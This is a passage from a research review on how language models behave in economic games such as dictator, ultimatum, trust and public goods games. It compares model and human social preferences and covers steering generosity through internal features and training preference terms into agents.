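People expected others to behave roughly as they did themselves, but GPT-4o cooperated almost every time while expecting only about half of other players to cooperate first. Its choices also barely changed with the payoffs. Across the six dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated first 94% to 100% of the time, while the share of people who did so ranged from 18% to 43%. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference to GPT-4o's choices.

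The utility function that van Leeuwen and Alger fitted to people gives GPT-4o a guilt weight of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and an envy weight of 0.04, compared with 0.16. GPT-4o thus behaved as though it strongly disliked being ahead and hardly minded being behind. Its Kantian weight was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for people. The noise estimate was much lower, at 1.8 compared with 7.2, because GPT-4o's answers were so uniform.

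Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was following a fixed rule, to cooperate whenever possible, rather than weighing the payoffs. They therefore treat the weights as a summary of its behaviour, not a description of how it decides. But a player with strong guilt would behave in much the same way. If the first player cooperates in the dilemma with the greatest temptation, the second can cooperate too, which gives each of them 45 points, or defect, which gives him 90 and the first player 10. Guilt reduces the value of defecting in proportion to the 80-point gap between them. With a guilt weight of 0.61, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2, so he cooperates. With the average human weight of 0.24, it is worth 70.8, so he defects.

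Ignoring the small Kantian term, any guilt weight above 0.56 favours sharing in all six dilemmas and all six trust games. GPT-4o's sharing rate also varied slightly, as this explanation predicts. It was between 86% and 90% in the three games where the formula gives sharing the smallest advantage, and at least 98% in the other nine. A stronger temptation to defect would distinguish the two explanations. For example, if joint cooperation earned only 30 points, a player with a guilt weight of 0.61 would defect, but one that always cooperates would not.

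In one case, payoffs clearly affected GPT-4o's decisions. When an unequal split left the responder with 20 of 100 points, GPT-4o accepted 96% of the time. When it left 15, acceptance fell to 54%, well below the human rate of 81%. Refusing gave both players 10 points, so turning down 15 meant giving up only 5 points, and an envy weight of just over 0.07 would be enough to justify it.

The small margins of error understate how uncertain these weights are. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later commentary by three of the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), reports a guilt weight of 0.67 and an envy weight of 0.18 for GPT-4o, with a Kantian weight too small to distinguish from zero. Guilt is well above the human level in both sets of estimates, but envy is unusually low only in the earlier paper.

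The wording of the instructions matters too. Lu and colleagues got the figures in the table using instructions they had adapted for a machine. When they used the exact instructions given to the human participants, GPT-4o also tended to cooperate with players who had already defected, which envy and guilt can't explain.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) also found more guilt than envy in Google's small Gemma-7B model, with weights of 0.54 and 0.45. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed the opposite order for people. The experiment is better evidence that the model's guilt outweighs its envy than it is for the exact weights. The paper inferred guilt from ultimatum offers, which may also reflect fear of refusal. The envy weight is probably too high, since Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer, and a player who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has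 an envy weight of at most 0.125 under the same formula.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini behaved very differently from GPT-4o in the Tilburg games. They almost never cooperated, shared or proposed an equal split, but they accepted unequal offers, and they expected little cooperation from others. Lu and colleagues used the same prompts for all three models, so the difference must come from the models. Chen and colleagues' general description of off-the-shelf assistants as "nice but naïve" fits GPT-4o much better than o3-mini and o4-mini.

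### What models expect from a trustee

GPT-4o returned money in the trust game far more often than it predicted others would. A model's predictions about others are therefore a poor measure of its own reciprocity.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, mainly measured how much models expect trustees to return. They tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. Each prompt described five earlier transactions, in which trustors had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The model then predicted what fraction the next trustee would return. The researchers used this prediction to generate five new transactions, showed them to the model in a new prompt, and repeated the process 30 times.

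The procedure works because each prediction combines the evidence in the prompt with the language model's prior expectations. Suppose those expectations match the results for people that Johnson and Mislin collected, with an average return of 37% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In Yan and colleagues' statistical model, these expectations carry as much weight as about 17 observed dollars, while the five tripled transfers provide 75. If the first trustees returned 90%, the language model would predict about 80%, then 72% in the next round, and its predictions would keep moving towards 37%. After 30 rounds, the initial 90% would have almost no influence.

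GPT-4.1's predictions of how much trustees would return came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people actually make. Predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two separate values, as if for two kinds of trustee.

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one earlier transaction, to check whether the expectations also predict behaviour. Predictions based on the model's own expectations correlated at 0.82 with the amounts it returned. But predictions based on human expectations did almost as well, and predictions that treated every return rate as equally likely still reached 0.79. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the earlier transaction in the prompt. The test is better evidence that GPT-4.1 copied what it had just seen than that it has a fixed level of trustworthiness.

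GPT-4.1's predictions also depended heavily on how the trustor was described. The model predicted that trustees would return about 18% to someone who was neither kind nor competent, 20% to someone who was only competent, 35% to someone who was only kind, and 45% to someone who was both.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The uncooperative o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this reasoning reduces cooperation. Li and Shirado compared pairs of models from four companies, one with reasoning and one without. In their public goods game, players could contribute only everything or nothing. The table shows the average gift in the dictator game and the cooperation rate in the other two games, from 100 trials each.

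| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Every reasoning model was less generous than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it. The Claude comparison is one of the fairest because extended thinking is a setting on the same model, whereas GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training.

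Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and reconsidering its first answer lowered the rate by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Because the steps can include an instruction to be selfish, these results don't show that careful thought leads to defection.

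The losses grew when models played together for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions then fell. In a group with two of each, the cooperation rate dropped from about 58% to below 50%.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer game that allowed rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Gürerk and colleagues had run a similar experiment with people in 2006.

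| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

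The four models without reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models. They almost never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, while o1-mini did so 69% of the time. Llama's cooperation and o1-mini's defection largely persisted when the payoffs changed and when the prompt presented the game as a story, so the difference between them probably comes from the models rather than the wording.

However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, the opposite of what the general claim predicts. The evidence is thin, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high reasoning setting only once and the other two settings five times each. Together with Claude's small change, the o3-mini result suggests that how developers train a reasoning model matters at least as much as the reasoning itself. OpenAI had developed its small reasoning models mainly for science and programming, where problems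 usually have one correct answer. In a public goods game played once, the answer that maximises a player's own payoff is to contribute nothing.

The type of game matters too. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's single-round games but gave 72% of its tokens in the longer game. Repetition and the chance of a reward both give a player a reason to contribute now for the sake of later rounds. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the longer game also allowed partial contributions.

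### Refusing, rewarding and punishing

Models are often less willing than people to refuse a bad offer. In Li and Shirado's ultimatum game, the smallest offer a model would accept averaged 10% of the money for GPT-4o, 7% for o1 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues, 2025), 17 open models played with assigned personalities that ranged from least to most selfish. As proposers, the models varied their offers with personality even more than people do, and the share of fair offers fell from 91% for the least selfish personality to 17% for the most selfish. As responders, they accepted between 75% and 92% of offers whatever the personality, whereas more selfish people were more likely to refuse.

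In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o paid to punish players who had mistreated somebody else in 98 of 100 trials, but it punished only 13 of 100 players who had failed to cooperate with it. For o1, the figures were 59 and 4. This pattern fits a player who has little envy but still enforces a norm. Not all models show it, since Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both games.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied punishment by third parties in more detail. Each player watched a dictator split 30 points with a recipient. The player had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

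All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment cost more. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the dictator kept 16 of the 30 points instead of an equal 15, and it stayed high up to a division of 20 and 10.

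The cost of punishing influenced the models less than it influenced people, though it influenced the two reasoning models more than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which none of the motives described so far would explain.

These results seem to conflict with those from the longer public goods game, where every model gave out more rewards than punishments while people did the reverse. This may be because Liu and colleagues' players could only punish or do nothing, whereas the public goods players could also reward contributors. The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated player a personal profile and told it to forget that it was an AI, so their experiment measured how models imitate people rather than how they behave as assistants.

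In the same study, people punished more often if they were asked, after seeing the division, to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotion was on scales from −100 to 100. The effect was about as large for o3-mini as for people, and considerably larger for the other three models. The ratings are not evidence that a model feels anything, since the question may just direct its attention to the unfairness. But a designer who adds such a question to an assistant's instructions could make the assistant more willing to spend its principal's money on punishing somebody over a single point.

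## Do a model's choices come from stable preferences?

A language model that splits £10 evenly with a stranger may have a general disposition to avoid inequality. If so, it should behave similarly when it divides a restaurant bill or haggles over a bicycle. Alternatively, it may recognise the task as the dictator game, which textbooks and papers have described many times, and repeat the answer it has seen most often. In that case, its choices in the game are weak evidence of how it will divide a bill. Both explanations can be partly true, and one may matter more than the other.

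### Disguising the game

The Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download. In its dictator game, the recipient could refuse an offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so a selfish dictator would offer nothing. Most models favoured offers near half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

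Some results look like a stable preference. The size of the pot hardly changed the models' offers, and neither did most attempts to give the models a personality. Across 60 invented characters, the choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the six other models in that test. A model's role mattered much more. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% of the pot when it advised the dictator and about 45% when it played the dictator.

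The models' explanations suggest that their choices came from recognising a familiar game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that such offers "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3's explanation for a tiny offer was that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. Both reasons fit the better-known ultimatum game, but in the game they were given, a dictator has no reason to fear refusal. The models seem to have confused the two games.

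Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refused, the trader sold at the full market price. The payoffs had the same structure as before, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell all the way there. The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise lowered offers partly because it led them to draw less on research about the dictator game.

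However, the disguise also replaced a fellow player with a financial institution. People tend to give less to more distant recipients, and a person who shares generously with friends would not give a bank half of her savings. The result therefore fits a model with a preference for fairness between individuals about as well as it fits one that was responding to a cue the disguise removed.

Cook and colleagues also fitted the envy-and-guilt formula and concluded that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do. Their data can't support that comparison. When the sum is fixed, a dictator's offers show only how steeply utility rises up to an even split and falls beyond it, both relative to the noise. Those two slopes aren't enough to determine the three unknowns of guilt, envy and noise. For Mistral v0.3, the estimates are about 1.8 for guilt, 1.7 for envy and 0.34 for noise,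 but values of 0.89, 0.14 and 0.10 predict the same offers. The data establish little more than that a model whose offers peak at half has a guilt weight above 0.5.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested how much wording matters by writing 40 versions of each of seven tasks without changing the payoffs. They used some versions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then applied it to another version and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that version. Their measure of mismatch is 0 when the two formulas give the same pattern of predictions and choices, and 1 when the patterns never overlap.

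| Task | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

These averages cover GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models. A formula for how one of these models shares money under one wording poorly predicts how it shares under another. But the measure describes the worst case, and on average across the tasks, wording explained only an extra 3 to 8 percentage points of the variation in choices. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the mismatch slightly overall but increased it by about a fifth in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well on the three tasks it was given, but none involved sharing.

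### Making the famous answer wrong

Disguising a game doesn't change which choice is best. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) also changed the payoffs, so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the best choice. The experiments used 12 fairly small models that run on a single graphics card.

In one altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gave the higher payoff in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of an ordinary repeated dilemma, when they have no future cooperation to protect. Here defecting gained nothing, so the model's behaviour looks more like a memorised pattern than a preference.

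In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refused got 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points. A responder who wants only points should refuse anything below 40. Only R1-Distill, the one model with special training in reasoning, did so. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

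Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised boundary, because people supposedly refuse offers below about a third. But mild guilt could produce the same choices. If refusing still leaves the proposer with nothing, a responder with no envy and a guilt weight of 0.2 values refusing at 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32, so she refuses 30 and accepts 33. She would also accept any offer in the ordinary game, where Qwen3-32B had no threshold either.

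Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they could name each experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict any of their behaviour in the games. This is evidence against the simplest recognition account, but 12 models are too few to detect a weak link, and a model might follow a familiar pattern without being able to name it.

Some behaviour fits neither account. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, even though the payoffs and the story stayed the same. Changes to presentation alone had a clear effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a selfish persona or moral language, had one in 56 of 111.

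*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs across companies and generations of models. This also complicates the recognition account, because models that simply repeated a shared literature should behave alike. The account could still hold if training determines which of several familiar answers a model repeats.

### Are stated preferences coherent?

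The best evidence for general preferences comes from choices that no famous experiment covers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or spending three hours translating legal documents. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapped the order and repeated the question. They then fitted utilities with the formula

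P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If one set of numbers predicts the choices well, the preferences are coherent.

The fit improved as models scored higher on a test of general knowledge, which Mazeika and colleagues use as a measure of scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including some disturbing ones. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

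However, a model could give coherent rankings without any disposition to act on them, by repeating what it had learned about how people usually rank mugs, money and legal translation. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more alike as the models got larger, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the cause.

The rankings may also change with the deployment context, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found for models' preferences between countries. If so, an exchange rate between lives measured in one setting may not hold in another. Similarly, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' numerical judgments of priced offers do not fit one stable utility in dollars.

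Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's preferences affect anything else it does. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and these predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Language-model judges compared the texts without seeing these promises.

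| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against disliked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against no such urging | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, but promising them a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. This shows that the preferences did not work as rewards. They may still guide choices, as when a conscientious translator does equally good work for two charities but donates to only one. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent. The donation result is more relevant than the writing competition to an assistant that advises people or spends their money.

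Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested coherence more formally, although they studied attitudes to risk instead of social preferences. In June 2026 they asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. All 12 ranked an investment with a higher return and less risk above one that was worse on both, and most rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Every model was averse to risk, but the strongest aversion was nearly four times the weakest, so two assistants given the same vague instruction could choose quite different investments.

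The strength of these preferences was much less stable than their order. When both options were identical, several models almost always chose the one with the same label. Adding a third, clearly worse investment changed the odds between the other two, which it should not do. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds stayed the same and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. GPT-4o averaged 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50, and the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.92. A designer could therefore trust most of these models' rankings when one option is clearly better, but not when two are close.

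### Changing generosity from the inside

Experiments that vary only the prompt give indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They gave it $100 to divide in a dictator game and calculated its average gift from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. With a neutral prompt, the average gift was 46.4% of the money.

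They then wrote two prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave 49.1% when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish. Because only that word changed, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the word and its effects.

At each of the model's 32 layers, this activity is a long list of numbers that mixes many signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as words about equal division. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activity under the selfish prompt from the activity under the generous one and measured how far the difference pointed in each feature's direction.

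To avoid features tied to one wording, they repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum or used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept features that ranked among the strongest in every pair and always pointed the same way, then selected the top 2,048 (0.024% of the total). Of the selected features linked to words about strategy, about two thirds promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

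To test whether the features linked to giving affect it, Zhang and colleagues swapped the features' activations (the strength of each feature) between the two prompts. Giving rose when they used the selfish prompt but set the features to their values under the generous one, and the reverse swap lowered it. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Swapping these under the generous prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size from the other candidates. The 10.3-point drop was more than a third of the gap between the two prompts.

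Finally, they combined the differences in 655 features into a steering vector, a fixed change that they could add to the model's activity under a neutral prompt:

new activity = old activity + strength × steering vector

A positive strength pushes the model towards its generous state and a negative one towards its selfish state. Zhang and colleagues built the vector from the dictator game alone but applied it to other games. In the trust game, the model as trustor normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% at a strength of 1 and 2.8% at −1. Contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with a positive strength and fell with a negative one. Answers to three short reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the vector did not simply make every number larger or smaller.

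These results show that a small set of features can change this model's choices in several games, which is evidence against the idea that it stores a separate answer for each game. Cook and colleagues found something similar in four other models. They built a vector from the currency-trade version of the dictator game, using prompts that called the model either fair or rational, and the vector also changed offers in the ordinary version.

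It is less clear that the features represent altruism. Steering towards generosity also raised the smallest ultimatum offer the model would accept, although altruism gives no reason to refuse an offer. A general tendency towards equal shares would explain this better. The three puzzles can't rule out this tendency, because none involves dividing anything. A better check would be to ask the model to divide 10 litres of paint between two tins.

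The experiment also doesn't show that the model has a stable disposition when nobody intervenes. The vector came from instructions to be generous or selfish, so adding it may work much like adding one of those words to the prompt. The unsteered model gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where the money would multiply. This difference is hard to explain by generosity alone. A model that recognised all these games as tests of sharing could respond to the vector in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how the features interact and may have found only part of the process. Larger or newer models may work differently.

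### Tests that could separate the two accounts

Experimenters could disguise the dictator game better by varying familiarity and social distance separately. They could present the game in its standard form and as an unfamiliar situation, using a flatmate as the recipient in one version of each and a bank in the other. A model that relies on recognising the game should change its behaviour when the familiar form disappears, even if the recipient stays the same. A model that cares about individuals should respond mainly to who the recipient is.

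Changing the payoffs is most informative when researchers first write down what each utility function predicts. Suppose a dictator has 10 units, and the recipient gets 1, 4 or 0.25 units for each unit given. The table compares a fixed habit of giving half with two of the utility functions described earlier.

| Recipient gets per unit given | Guilt weight of 0.6 | Weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff | Habit of giving half |
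|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the standard game, guilt and habit both lead to a gift of 5, but in the other two games they lead to different gifts. Zhang and colleagues included multipliers of 4 and 0.25 in their steering tests, so their set-up could also be used for this comparison, without steering.

Researchers could test whether a preference extends beyond money by estimating a model's preference weights from cash games and using them to predict how it divides unfamiliar goods, such as hours in a shared workshop or parking permits on a street. To make the predictions precise, they would first need to ask the model how much each person values an hour or a permit. If the model merely remembers results about money, its choices should be much harder to predict.

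Real consequences are the hardest to add. Experimenters could pay real recipients according to a model's choices, but the model cannot check that the payments are real. A more natural test would use a job the model already does, such as handling refunds for a shop with a fixed monthly budget. Researchers could use its choices in games to predict how it would treat a customer with a weak claim, then compare the prediction with the refunds it paid.

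## Can a chosen social preference be trained into a model?

A designer could choose a utility function and train a system to follow it, rather than discovering what a model already prefers. One way is to add a social term to the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. Another is to train a language model on examples of choices that maximise the utility function.

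### Social terms in the reward

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five simulated agents in two video games. In Cleanup, an agent earns a point for each apple it eats, but apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents can fine each other in both games. Agents that learned only from their own points did badly in both.

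Hughes and colleagues therefore put the envy-and-guilt formula into the reward. They had to adapt it, because agents earn points at different moments. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one five steps later, neither is ahead in any sense that matters. They compared running totals instead:

running total = d × previous running total + points just earned

where d is below 1, so old points gradually fade.

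The best results came with a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5, but these numbers can't be compared directly with estimates for people, because a running total makes each apple count for many steps. If d is 0.95, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 and so on, which comes to 20. With a guilt weight of 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of all the others would lose about one point in guilt for that apple, as much as it gained by eating it. In a one-shot dictator game, the same weight would describe somebody who is almost selfish.

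Guilt worked best in Cleanup, if enough agents had it. Envy worked best in Harvest, where even one envious agent in five could sustain cooperation by fining those that took too much. Hughes and colleagues argue that the social term helps agents learn by giving them earlier feedback. Stripping a patch reduces everyone's harvest much later, but guilt or a fine follows at once, so an agent can more easily connect the penalty with its action.

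In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined altruism with fairness by applying the constant-elasticity function to future points rather than past ones. In Cleanup, they set the weight on an agent's own points to 0.3 and r, which they call the fairness coefficient, to 0.2. If two agents share 10 points equally, each has a utility of 5. If one takes all 10, its utility is 0.02 and the other's is 1.7. The table shows ten runs with two agents in a version of Cleanup where attempts to clean failed half the time.

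| What each agent maximised | Runs in which both cleaned | Total points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 |
| Average points of the two agents | 0 | 0.18 |
| Own points with envy and guilt | 2 | 0.14 |
| Own points | 0 | 0.12 |

The agents rewarded only for the average earned much less than those also rewarded for equality. They settled into one cleaning while the other ate, and never learned that they would produce more if both cleaned. A designer who wants a high total may therefore do better by also rewarding something else, such as equality.

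The advantage was smaller when cleaning always worked. Both agents then cleaned in six runs with altruism and fairness, compared with three with envy and guilt. Agents using the altruism and fairness method also earned the most in Harvest, but Wei and colleagues ran that comparison from a single random starting point. They note that their agents tended not to punish free riders.

### Estimating what others gain

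Both methods give each agent access to the others' points. That is easy in a simulation, but an assistant can't look up how much a refund or an aisle seat is worth to somebody. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this access. Its agents learn to predict their own rewards from what they see and do, then use the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what they see them do.

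In the Escape Room game, a door opens if at least three of five agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses a point. Every agent waiting at the door then gets 10 points, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. An agent that has earned 10 points at the door can infer that another agent standing there earns 10 too. The best groups using such estimates reached 17, as did groups that saw the true rewards.

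In a five-agent version of Cleanup, the most productive group was made up of benevolent agents that saw everyone's true rewards. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but split both the apples and the cleaning about equally.

These inequity-averse agents also needed a forecast of what each agent would earn next. Without one, an agent that had just cleaned the river looked poor, even though apples were about to grow for it. But when agents could see only part of the map, the forecast led them to react to earnings gaps that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed. Benevolent agents that used their estimates to adjust what they learned from each action, without changing the reward, continued to cooperate.

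The method assumes that everyone values the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents. Those agents still ate about as many apples as the others, and so ended up with about twice the reward. The problem remained even when the agents could see the true rewards. An assistant that judged other people's gains by its own reward function might divide wine equally among a group even if one of them doesn't drink.

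### Training on worked answers

The agents in these games start with no habits, whereas a language model already has many. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning to change such habits. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and received moral rewards based either on its actions or on their consequences. This training could make it unlearn a selfish strategy. Training with action-based rewards carried over better to four other games than training with consequence-based ones.

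*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) rewarded a model's moral reasoning and found the opposite order. On unfamiliar scenarios, scores for following the chosen theory rose by 0.757 when the theory was based on consequences and by 0.450 when it was based on duties. So neither kind of moral rule seems to transfer better in general.

Lu and colleagues used a simpler method with GPT-4o. They calculated the best choices under a utility function and trained the model to reproduce them. They did this separately for a selfish function and a Kantian one with k = 0.5, which weights self-interest and Kantian concern equally.

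All the examples came from one game, the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Lu and colleagues generated 400 sets of payoffs for each function. They assumed other players would behave as participants in the Tilburg experiment had expected on average, with 33% cooperating when they moved first, 28% cooperating after the first player cooperated and 11% cooperating after the first player defected.

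In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. Suppose a selfish first player believes the second will cooperate with probability 0.28 if she cooperates and 0.11 if she defects. She expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she moves second, she always defects, because she gets 90 instead of 81 when the first player cooperates and 38 instead of 34 when the first player defects.

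A Kantian also considers what would happen if both players followed her strategy. If both followed the selfish strategy, the first player would get 34 and the second 90, an average of 62. If both cooperated first and returned cooperation, each would get 81. With k = 0.5, this difference outweighs the 9 points she gives up by returning cooperation, so she returns it, but she still defects against a defector.

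Each training example contained instructions, a game and an answer with the calculations. In 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues made sure that the best choice differed from what other types of player, such as altruists, would do. They then tested both trained versions on all 18 Tilburg games. They also used a persona prompt to tell untrained GPT-4o either to earn as much as possible for itself or to consider what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

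| Choice | Selfish prompt | Selfish training | Kantian prompt | Kantian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first in the dilemma | 66% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 100% | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Cooperate after defection | 34% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Invest as trustor | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Share as trustee | 97% | 55% | 99% | 88% |
| Propose an equal split | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
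| Accept an unequal split | 95% | 56% | 52% | 49% |

The selfish prompt clearly failed. GPT-4o always cooperated with players who had cooperated, even when defecting would have doubled its points, and it cooperated with defectors more often than it did without the prompt. Lu and colleagues conclude that persona prompts do not make the model respond properly to payoffs. With the Kantian prompt, GPT-4o did respond to payoffs, accepting all unequal offers that gave it 40 points and none that gave it 15. But refusing left both players with 10 points, so a Kantian should have accepted every offer.

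Prompts may work better for helping a model imitate different kinds of people than for making it follow a utility function consistently. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that telling language models how much weight to put on others' welfare brought their play closer to people's in a social dilemma.

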